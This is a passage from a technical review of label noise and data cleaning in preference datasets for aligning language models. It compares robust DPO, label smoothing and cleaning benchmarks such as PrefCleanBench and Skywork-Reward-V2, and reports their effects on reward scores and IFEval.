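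Wrong labels shrink strong preferences the most. If 99% of careful labelers prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, the observed probability of preferring A is 79%, and the log-odds gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35. At that flip rate, no pair can look more lopsided than 80 to 20, so a response that plainly breaks the user's constraint will look only a little worse than one with a milder fault.

The ranking survives, however. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

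$$p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so the labels still favor the preferred response more than 50% of the time. With enough data, a model can still learn which response is better.

To find out how much data is enough, we can use Fisher information, which measures how precisely one label pins down the reward gap $\Delta$. A clean label carries $p(1-p)$. A label with flips carries

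$$I_e = \frac{(dp_{\text{obs}}/d\Delta)^2}{p_{\text{obs}}(1-p_{\text{obs}})} = (1-2e)^2\,\frac{p^2(1-p)^2}{p_{\text{obs}}(1-p_{\text{obs}})}$$

For a near-even pair, $p$ and $p_{\text{obs}}$ are both close to one half, so flips multiply the information by about $(1-2e)^2$. At 20% flips this factor is 0.36, so the developer needs $1/0.36 \approx 2.8$ times as many labels for the same precision. The developer needs 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. Clearer pairs lose a larger share of their information, and at $p = 0.8$ and 20% flips they need 3.8 times as many labels. However, it still takes fewer labels to tell which response is better in a clearer pair than in a near-even one.

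This calculation treats the labels as repeated measurements of the same gap. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the model has to pool evidence across similar pairs, and finding the individual errors is much harder. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, proved a limit on this. Suppose we know the true gap $\Delta$, and a flip is as likely as not. The best possible guess about whether a single label was flipped is still wrong with probability

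$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(|\Delta|)}$$

When the reward gap between two responses is 1.39, an honest labeler picks the less popular one 20% of the time. A good reward model can therefore estimate which response most people prefer, but it can't distinguish a labeling mistake from a minority opinion. A later section covers experiments on whether to remove or flip labels that disagree with the majority.

### Systematic bias

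Now suppose labelers choose by quality plus a bonus for length. The three bullets are better than the paragraph by 1 point of reward, but the paragraph gets a bonus of 1.5 for being longer. Unbiased labelers would prefer the bullets 73% of the time, but these labelers prefer them only 38%, since $\sigma(1 - 1.5) = 0.38$. More labels would make the model's estimate of the 38% more precise, but the model would still wrongly rank the paragraph above the bullets.

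The average error rate can hide this. A dataset with 20% wrong labels may have most of its errors in pairs where the better answer is short, and most of the labels on those pairs may be wrong.

In a simulation with a known linear reward, Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, the angle between the learned and true reward directions was about 0.15 in both settings. With plain DPO, the angle rose to 0.38 under random flips and to 0.59 under flips tied to the feature, an increase about twice as large. Random flips also did some damage because the number of samples was finite.

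### Losses that allow for flips

If the developer knows the flip rate, a different loss can correct for it. Write $L(A,B)$ for the DPO loss when the label says that A beats B. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, wanted a loss $\hat{L}$ whose average over the possible flips equals the loss on the clean label. This has to hold whichever response is truly better:

$$(1-e)\,\hat{L}(A,B) + e\,\hat{L}(B,A) = L(A,B)$$

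$$(1-e)\,\hat{L}(B,A) + e\,\hat{L}(A,B) = L(B,A)$$

Multiplying the top equation by $1-e$ and the bottom one by $e$, then subtracting, removes $\hat{L}(B,A)$. Since $(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$, the result is

$$\hat{L}(A,B) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(A,B) - e\,L(B,A)}{1-2e}$$

When 20% of labels are flipped (e = 0.2), the robust DPO loss is 1.33 times the usual loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the reversed label. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many samples as DPO with clean labels, which is the same factor as in the information calculation. Their result applies to a simplified class of models and requires the SFT model's responses to be varied enough.

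Label smoothing, which practitioners were already using under the name conservative DPO or cDPO, has a plus sign instead:

$$\bar{L}(A,B) = (1-e)\,L(A,B) + e\,L(B,A)$$

The sign makes a large difference. In the example, robust DPO recovers the true gap of 1.39 given enough data. Label smoothing adds a further 20% of reversed labels to data that already contains 20%. Its target probability is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.68 = 0.61$, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.44, further from the true gap than plain DPO's.

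Label smoothing does guard against overconfidence. Given a single label, plain DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap, while smoothing with $e = 0.2$ stops widening it at 1.39. Robust DPO lacks this protection because its loss on a single pair has no lower limit, so a network that can memorize individual labels could widen their gaps indefinitely. The proof rules this out by assuming bounded parameters, but in practice the developer has to limit the training.

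There is also a third correction, which uses the exact probability of the recorded label:

$$-\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's gap in favor of the recorded choice. This loss also recovers the true gap given enough data, but it treats labels that look wrong very differently. The table compares the four losses at $e = 0.2$, including the weight each gives to a label to which the model assigns only a 2% chance of being right.

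| Loss | Learned gap (true gap 1.39) | Weight of the suspicious label | Assumption about $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.98 | Zero |
| Label smoothing | 0.44 | 0.78 | One chosen value for all pairs |
| Robust DPO | 1.39 | 1.31 | One known rate below 50% for all pairs |
| Exact likelihood | 1.39 | 0.06 | A known rate, which may vary by pair |

Robust DPO gives even more weight than DPO to a label that is probably wrong, and relies on the correct labels to outweigh it on average. The exact likelihood gives such a label almost no weight. This helps when the model's preference is right, but when it is mistaken, the labels that could correct it also get almost no weight.

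Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset, so Chowdhury and colleagues tuned it as a hyperparameter. A wrong value can cause large errors. If the true rate is 20% but the developer sets it to 30%, robust DPO learns a gap of 2.94 instead of 1.39. Setting the rate too high also exaggerates the majority's lead when users really disagree. If users split 60 to 40 and no labels are flipped, a rate of 30% turns the split into 75 to 25.

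In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that a single error rate is unrealistic because some pairs are harder to judge. They use the exact likelihood with a separate rate for each pair, which they predict from the responses' lengths, how improbable the text is under the model, and the model's own reward scores. This can account for labelers making more mistakes on long answers, but not directly for labelers favoring long answers, because the predicted rate stays the same when the two responses swap places.

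Correcting for a single flip rate doesn't remove a bias in the labels. In the simulation by Luo and colleagues, robust DPO and plain DPO had the same angles, 0.38 with random flips and 0.59 with biased ones. Robust DPO reduced the overall error by estimating the strength of the preferences more accurately.

### Experiments that inject noise

Researchers can test these predictions by flipping a known share of labels they trust. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write movie reviews and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive review in each pair. They trained on 10,000 pairs and flipped 40% of the labels. DPO reached a final reward of 0.99 on the clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO reached 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99. This order matches the theory, but the task is easy, and the team had removed pairs whose reviews were close in sentiment.

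They also trained on Anthropic-HH without adding noise. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and label smoothing by 39%. Robust DPO worked best with an assumed noise rate of 10%, although the relabelers at Yeh's lab disagreed with 25% of the labels in their sample. The team chose the 10% setting by accuracy on test labels from the same dataset, which also contain errors, so it doesn't measure the noise.

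Gao and colleagues varied the amount of noise more systematically. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter T5 model on summaries and on helpful dialogue. They took the true preferences from an 11-billion-parameter reward model and corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. Adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half of the comparisons, and with 50% it lost more often than it won. This fits the theory, in which the signal disappears at 50%. The 30% drop in win rate from 10% more flips, which Xu and colleagues cite from this work, only applies to data that is already very noisy.

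The team compared uniform random flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect pairs with similar rewards, and found that all three did similar damage at equal rates. They concluded that the rate of noise matters rather than the type. However, none of the three favored a feature such as length, so the conclusion holds only for noise that favors no such feature. The type did matter for filtering, because keeping only pairs with a clear difference in reward helped against the noise in close pairs, even when it removed over half of the data, but didn't help against uniform flips. The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

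Luo and colleagues ran a newer version of this test, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with preferences from an AI judge. They used three seeds and gave robust DPO and label smoothing the true flip rate. The table shows win rates against DPO trained without injected flips, so 50% means a method matched that baseline.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
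|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Robust DPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Label smoothing again did worse than DPO. Robust DPO did better, but its performance still fell as the noise grew. RW-DPO, the team's own method, gives less weight to labels that conflict with the model's preferences. PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's preferences to treat each pair as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied.

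Some of the gain from these two methods must come from something other than correcting the injected flips, so the evidence that they find the wrong labels is weaker than their win rates suggest. Both also beat DPO by about 3 to 4 points when no labels had been flipped. When Luo's team checked where PLC-DPO applied its corrections, the share that fell on flipped pairs was no higher than chance. In their own test with 20% flips, however, Cho and colleagues found that flipped pairs got a higher "flipped" score than other pairs about 73% of the time. For RW-DPO, the share of corrections that fell on flipped pairs was 1.7 to 2.6 times chance, yet its average win rate was practically the same as PLC-DPO's.

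### Injected and natural noise

An experiment that injects noise into preference labels measures the effect of the added errors, but not how many labels were already wrong. If 20% of UltraFeedback's labels were already wrong and researchers flipped a random 20% of all labels, the total error rate would be $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$, and the "clean" baseline would have 20%. Gao's team avoided this problem by taking all their labels from a reward model, but this made any bias in that model part of the ground truth.

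Recent work still mostly uses uniform flips. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), for example, swaps the two responses with a preset probability and changes nothing else. An injected flip always has a correct label to recover, whereas most of the low-agreement pairs in Anthropic-HH came from differences in taste or standards.

The tie experiment by Cho's team comes closer to testing pairs with no real winner, because it replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. The team also checked the method on MultiPref, which records several people's judgments of each pair. The average weight for "tied" was 0.081 when people agreed unanimously, 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most called it a tie. These averages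 rise in the expected order, but the differences are so small that the weight would be a poor guide to any single pair.

These experiments also used classifiers, reward models or judges to score the trained models, not constraint checkers, so they don't show how often a model trained on 20% wrong labels would return four bullets instead of three. Neither Gao's nor Luo's team trained a language model on labels with a deliberate length bias and compared it with one trained on the same number of randomly flipped labels, which would directly test the theory's most important distinction.

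## Experiments that clean preference data

When researchers inject noise into a dataset, they know which labels they flipped. The wrong labels in a public preference dataset are unmarked, so a cleaning method has to estimate which they are, and its errors remove good pairs or make correct labels wrong. Several teams have tested cleaning methods on real datasets, mostly by comparing a model trained on the original data with the same model trained on the cleaned data.

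### Thirteen methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li's PrefCleanBench compares 13 methods on four datasets. Anthropic-HH has about 161,000 training pairs and UltraFeedback about 55,000. PKU-SafeRLHF has 73,000 pairs, with prompts that language models wrote to cover 19 kinds of harm. HelpSteer2 has 8,700 pairs, and most of its prompts come from conversations that chatbot users shared online.

The main experiment trains Llama3-8B with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO on the pairs, making one pass over the data in each stage. The cleaned dataset replaces the original in both stages. URM, a reward model not used in the cleaning, then scores the trained model's responses to test prompts.

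Eight of the methods look for wrong labels. They use four ways of flagging pairs, each with one version that removes the flagged pairs and another that flips their labels. The simplest has GPT-4o score both responses and flags the pair if the rejected one scores higher. The reward-gap method trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and flags the 10% to 40% of pairs in which the chosen response has the smallest average lead over the rejected one. The other two use votes from six public reward models. One flags a pair when all six score the rejected response higher, and the other when more than half do.

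The other five methods use rules of thumb about quality. Two of them attach descriptive tags to each prompt and keep only 6,000 prompts, either those with the most tags or those with the most varied ones. Three use a score for instruction-following difficulty:

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{ppl}(y \mid x)}{\text{ppl}(y)}$$

Here ppl is perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text worse. A score above 1 means that seeing the prompt $x$ doesn't help the model predict the response $y$. One method removes pairs according to the chosen response's score, and two others compare the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

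The table shows the average reward for every method with Llama3-8B and DPO.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
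| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Most varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
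| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest reward on all four datasets. The gain was large on Anthropic-HH (6.00 to 7.29) and small on UltraFeedback (4.11 to 4.25). But cleaning lowered the average reward in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset.

### How the majority vote works

Each of the six reward models scores both responses, and votes against the label if the rejected response scores higher. Four votes are enough to remove the pair. The size of the score difference doesn't matter, so models with different scoring scales can vote together. Suppose a rambling paragraph is labeled better than three accurate bullets. If five models score the bullets higher, the pair is removed, but if the models split three to three, it stays.

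Voting helps most when the models make different mistakes. If each model judged 75% of pairs correctly and their errors were independent, the committee would catch 83% of the wrong labels, compared with 75% for a single model, and remove 4% of the correct ones, compared with 25%. The real committee probably falls well short of this, because its members are related. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the top open reward models to one earlier family, Skywork-Reward. At least four of the six committee members belong to that family or share its base models or training data, and so does URM, which scores the results.

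Yeh and Li offer another explanation for the committee's success. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge keeps the pair about half the time, whereas a committee's votes are mixed, so it is more likely to remove the pair. The voting rule doesn't support this. If six models voted at random, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than the single judge.

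Their reading of the flagged pairs is more convincing. They examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses to these prompts were generic or invented, and neither deserved to be labeled better.

### Cleaning compared with a different base model or algorithm

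Yeh and Li repeated the majority-vote experiment with four more base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, phi-2 and Llama3.2-1B) and, on Llama3-8B, with seven more training algorithms. The table compares the gain from cleaning, averaged over the five base models with DPO, with the average gap between two base models, or two algorithms, on the uncleaned data. We use the average gap because the range from best to worst would exaggerate the importance of base models and algorithms, since there are five base models and eight algorithms but only two versions of the data.

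| Dataset | Gain from cleaning | Gap between two base models | Gap between two algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +2.12 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Anthropic-HH | +1.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.04 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.05 | 1.34 | 0.53 |

On PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH, cleaning the data made more difference than a typical change of base model or algorithm, and it helped all five base models. Llama3.2-1B scored 7.43 on cleaned PKU-SafeRLHF data, above the 6.32 that Llama3-8B reached on the original. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the average gain was almost zero, and Llama3-8B, the model in the main experiment, happened to gain the most of the five. The results on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 are probably the relevant ones for a developer who wants better instruction following, because these datasets are closer to ordinary requests, while the other two contain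 many harmful prompts.

The score gaps between the five base models are weak evidence about architecture, because the models are all transformers of broadly similar design and they differ in pretraining data and size. Llama3-8B and Llama3.2-1B come from the same family, but their Anthropic-HH scores differ by 1.56, almost the full range across the five models (1.78).

The gaps between algorithms are also hard to interpret, because Yeh and Li list one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for all of them. But cleaning helped fairly consistently across algorithms, raising the score in 30 of the 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The exceptions were KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF, which lost 0.46, and CPO on HelpSteer2, which fell to 4.31 from 6.92, the best score of any algorithm on the original data. However, GPT-4o judged the CPO model trained on cleaned data to be at least as good as the one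 trained on the original data on 70.5% of the test prompts, so it isn't clear that the responses got that much worse.

The algorithms include robust DPO, a loss that corrects for a known rate of flipped labels. If wrong labels were the main fault in these datasets, cleaning should help robust DPO less than it helps plain DPO.

| Gain from cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
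|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Robust DPO | +1.15 | +0.13 | +1.14 | +0.34 |

The gain was clearly smaller only on PKU-SafeRLHF. This suggests that the vote mostly removes problems other than flipped labels, such as pairs with a bad prompt or two bad responses, which correcting for flips cannot repair. Robust DPO was also a poor substitute for cleaning here. Even on cleaned data, it scored below plain DPO on the original data for all four datasets, although it might have done better with a tuned flip rate.

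### Limits of the benchmark

The largest gap in the design is that it has no control for dataset size. On Anthropic-HH, the two tag methods kept 6,000 prompts from a dataset of 161,000 pairs without using the labels. They still raised the average reward by 0.72 and 0.77, more than half the gain from majority voting. The tags may have selected better prompts, or Llama3-8B may have done better with much less training on this dataset. Training on random subsets of matching size would have settled the question for both the tag methods and majority voting.

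Chance also seems to move the scores by a few tenths. When Yeh and Li removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of UltraFeedback by difficulty gap, the average rewards were 4.17, 3.72, 3.71 and 3.99. It is hard to see why the true effect would fall and then rise, and the swings are larger than the 0.14 that majority voting gained on the same dataset. For methods that need a removal rate, the main results use whichever rate worked best, which inflates their scores. Majority voting has no such setting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models voted against cut the reward by 3.05, but removing every pair that at least four voted against raised it by 2.16, a difference that label errors alone can't easily explain.

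The gains on Anthropic-HH, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 also appeared under two other reward models. On UltraFeedback, one showed a small gain and the other a tiny loss (0.563 to 0.560). GPT-4o also compared models trained on the original and cleaned data, but on only 200 prompts per dataset, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. The reported win-tie rate counts ties as wins for the model trained on cleaned data. If 30% of comparisons end in a tie, two equally good models will score 65%, so the 65% that majority voting reached on UltraFeedback may mean no improvement.

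PrefCleanBench is good evidence that the choice of cleaning method matters and that some datasets benefit much more from cleaning than others. But none of these scores comes from a constraint checker, so they don't show whether a model trained on the cleaned data is more likely to follow an instruction such as writing exactly three bullets.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues cleaned preference data on a far larger scale to train reward models. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses that language models wrote.

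The team began with 80,000 pairs and had language models write notes on each one, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Human annotators then checked the labels under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have code executed. They could consult leading language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. The team calls these human-verified labels gold.

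A reward model trained on labels from language models then predicted the gold labels. For each gold pair, the team retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved eight if the prediction was wrong and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, if it was correct with confidence $p$, which is one pair at 90% confidence and four at 55%. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs, fewer than half of which had gone through full human verification.

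The remaining tens of millions of pairs went through automatic consistency checks. The team trained another reward model on the human-verified labels alone. One check kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model so far or the language-model judges. Where the best reward model disagreed with a label, language models could also relabel the pair, again guided by gold examples. In the end, 26 million pairs remained.

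The team's earlier reward model averaged 69.1 on seven tests of reward models, and the new one averaged 85.8. Both were based on Llama-3.1-8B. But the new model was trained on about 26 million preference pairs, compared with 80,000 for the earlier one, so cleaning alone doesn't explain the 16.7-point gain.

An experiment inside the pipeline comes closer to isolating the effect of curation. Using an early version of the data, the team trained reward models on the same accumulated pool before and after filtering. By the eighth round, models trained on the raw pool averaged 72.2 and those trained on the filtered pool averaged 79.0, even though filtering leaves fewer pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to beat the starting model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

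Changing the base model while keeping the 26 million pairs also changed the scores. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8, Gemma-2-9B 82.8 and Qwen3-8B 79.3. This spread of 6.5 points is about the same as the 6.8 points from filtering. The spread was wider in the test category closest to instruction following, which tests whether the reward model can recognize responses that obey precise instructions. The old Llama-based model scored 42.5 there and the new one 66.2, but Qwen3-8B scored only 49.1 with the same data as the new model. Here too, the gap includes differences in pretraining.

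Liu and colleagues then used the old and new Llama-based reward models to train two language models by reinforcement learning. They scored each pairing of reward model and language model by its average on four chat benchmarks.

| | Old reward model | New reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6 | 40.9 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 52.3 | +6.4 |
| Gap between base models | 14.3 | 11.4 | |

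The better reward model added about 8 points on average, and switching from Llama to Qwen added about 13. The Llama model had scored 33.2 after SFT, and training with the old reward model lowered that score. A team that had to use Llama could instead replace the reward model's data and slightly beat Meta's own instruction-tuned version (40.2).

New loss functions improved reward models less than new data did. Among the 27-billion-parameter models derived from Gemma 2, the older Skywork-Reward model from Liu and colleagues, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, had the highest average (71.2). QRM, which predicts a distribution of scores, averaged 65.0. Liu and colleagues rightly limit this finding to one family of models.

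Curation by language models without human guidance added 0.1 points in the first round, while human curation added 2.3. In a separate test, annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had notes on each pair, and 3.2 when they used the full protocol and its tools. The procedure therefore seems to matter more than whether people are involved. The three sets of pairs in this test gave results up to 0.6 points apart before relabelling, so a gain of 0.1 or 0.4 could be chance. On objective questions, language models alone agreed with gold labels 75% of the time, people without tools 81%, and language models with human guidance and similar gold examples 93%.

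### Removing or flipping suspect labels

In PrefCleanBench, flipping the labels of preference pairs usually did worse than removing the pairs. In Skywork-Reward-V2, however, adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average score from 79.0 to 83.0 in the eighth round and from 85.8 to 88.6 in the final model. The results most likely differ because the judges differed in accuracy.

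Flipping every label that a judge disagrees with is the same as using the judge's labels throughout. Suppose the original labels and the judge are each 75% right, and their errors are independent. Flipping then leaves the dataset still 75% right, while removing the pairs on which they disagree leaves a smaller dataset that is 90% right. If the judge is much more accurate, the flipped labels are about as reliable as the ones it confirms, so flipping keeps useful data that removal would discard.

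Liu and colleagues measured this accuracy by having people check samples of the kept and flipped pairs.

| Reward models that made the decision | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork-Reward models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best model and human-label model together | 86% | 92% |

Under the label-noise formula for random flips, a label for a close pair that is right 60% of the time carries about 4% as much information as a clean one, while a label that is right 92% of the time carries about 71%. The PrefCleanBench committee also includes one of the two older models. When Liu's team repeated the curation without human guidance, flipping stopped helping. The average in the eighth round was 74.2 before flipping and 74.5 after.

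Flipping also can't fix a pair in which neither response is better. Yeh and Li give this as their main explanation, and it fits the greetings and vague questions they found among the flagged pairs. Liu's annotators, by contrast, prioritized objective, uncontroversial choices and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. PrefCleanBench's training procedure adds to the risk because its SFT stage teaches the model to reproduce the chosen response. A wrong flip therefore trains the model to write the worse response as well as to prefer it. A reward model avoids this added harm because it doesn't learn to write responses.

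Flipping did work on Anthropic-HH in PrefCleanBench. After a majority vote, it reached 7.01, close to the 7.29 from removal, and after a unanimous vote it beat removal by 6.84 to 6.28. Anthropic-HH may contain more plain labeling mistakes than the other datasets. If so, the best treatment depends on the kind of fault as well as on the judge.

### What cleaning does to IFEval scores

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) provide the missing evidence on explicit constraints in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They audited five public DPO datasets by having a reward model score every pair. In four of them, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth was Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected response has a planted bug, so the difference is easier to detect. The reward model also makes mistakes, and its training data included UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets.

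The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the same SFT data and trained each with DPO on each dataset, keeping the training settings fixed. They repeated the training after removing the pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the label. The table shows the IFEval scores. "ORPO mix" is a dataset named after an algorithm.

| Preference data | Llama, original | Llama, filtered | Qwen, original | Qwen, filtered |
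|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 72.5 | | 68.1 | |
| TuluDPO | 80.4 | 80.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| ORPO mix | 71.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.6 | 72.2 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 72.8 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 73.2 |

Filtering raised the IFEval score in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.6 points and 1.2 on average. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a score in the seventies has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and no single gain is convincing. But gains in all ten comparisons are unlikely to be luck, and they came even though the filtered datasets were smaller. This is the most direct evidence here that cleaning preference data improves constraint following, though the effect is small.

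The choice of dataset made a much larger difference. Scores from the best and worst original datasets differ by 10.5 points for Llama and 7.9 for Qwen. With the dataset fixed, the two base models differ by 2.5 points on average, with Llama ahead on TuluDPO and HelpSteer2 and Qwen ahead on the other three. Training on three of the datasets lowered Llama's IFEval score below its SFT level, so preference training on unsuitable data can damage constraint following. Some of TuluDPO's lead comes from its size, since it has about 270,000 pairs and is by far the largest of the five.

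Djuhera and colleagues also built a new mixture from the five datasets. Their first version, with 170,000 pairs, kept well-written prompts whose chosen response had a high reward and outscored the rejected one. It improved the average over 14 benchmarks but scored about a point below TuluDPO on IFEval for both base models. The filters had removed many of the information-seeking and reasoning prompts. The team added 17,000 pairs, mainly mathematics and code, and then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality. The last 3,000 raised IFEval by about a point for each model, which suggests a filter for general quality can remove examples that models need for instruction following.

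The final mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs and beat TuluDPO on IFEval with all eight models tested, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The team revised the recipe after seeing results for Llama and Qwen on the same benchmarks, so those two gains may be slightly inflated, but the other six models weren't used to revise it. Using only some of the filters didn't work. With the reward filter alone, the mixture scored 77.6 on IFEval with Llama, below TuluDPO's 80.4, even though the same kind of filter had slightly improved TuluDPO when applied to that dataset alone. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the balance of tasks, which a method that only detects wrong labels doesn't account for.

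### Rewriting the prompts

If the prompt is at fault, a developer can try to repair it. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) tested this on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts in *Instruction Quality Matters*. The model being trained writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. If the lower score falls below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on seven criteria, such as clarity, completeness and whether it can be answered, and rewrites it. The model responds to the new prompt, and the cycle repeats up to three times. The reward model then labels the better response as chosen.

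The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

| | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, DPO | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama3-8B, SimPO | 15.9% | 20.3% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 16.8% | 17.4% |

The rewritten prompts helped in all four cases, but Llama gained several times as much as Mistral. Mistral was about a point ahead on the original prompts under both algorithms, but Llama was ahead on the rewritten ones.

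With Llama and DPO, filtering the original data by reward to remove weak examples lowered the win rate from 11.9% to 9.0%. Similarly, 10 of the 13 methods in PrefCleanBench lowered the average reward on UltraFeedback. The prompts in that dataset seem worth keeping if someone can repair them.

Part of the gain depends on the reward model, which both selected the weak prompts and labelled the pairs. When Lee and colleagues used a different model to label the pairs, the gain for Llama with DPO shrank from 6.9 points to 2.2. GPT-4o's writing ability also contributed. In a test where GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once, the win rate was 16.2% without feedback on the seven criteria and 19.5% with it.

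Rewriting prompts can also change what the user asked for. Human evaluators found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the core task. Even a rewrite that keeps the task may specify details the user left open. For example, "summarize this" may become a request for three bullets on the main findings. The pair built from that prompt can teach the model to meet a clear request, but not how to handle the vague one the user sent.

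The method was less reliable when the model generated new training data over several rounds. Length-controlled win rates rose by less than a point in each of three setups. In two of them, the average score fell on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades. Lee's team looked at individual cases and found that the drops often came from tasks with a strict output format.

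## Experiments that select or clean instruction data

An SFT example has no rejected response, so selection methods have to score each example by itself or by its relation to other examples. Much of this work grew out of a 2023 claim that a small, carefully chosen dataset is enough for SFT.

### LIMA and AlpaGasus

Zhou and colleagues made this claim with LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples. They selected 750 of these from community forums using signals such as upvotes, wrote the other 250 by hand, and gave the responses a uniform style (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *Long Is More for Alignment*, 2024). People preferred the resulting model to models trained on noisier datasets ten times as large (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, 2025).

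In AlpaGasus, Chen and colleagues automated the selection of training examples. They had GPT-3.5 grade the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a dataset written by an earlier OpenAI model, on a scale from 1 to 5. They kept the about 9,000 examples that scored at least 4.5 and reported that training on these gave a better model than training on all 52,000.

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) reports that studies of selection methods usually have a language model compare answers from a model trained on the selected subset with answers from one trained on the full dataset, and count a win rate above 50% as a success. Such a win doesn't show that the method found the best examples, since random subsets often beat the full dataset too in the paper's experiments.

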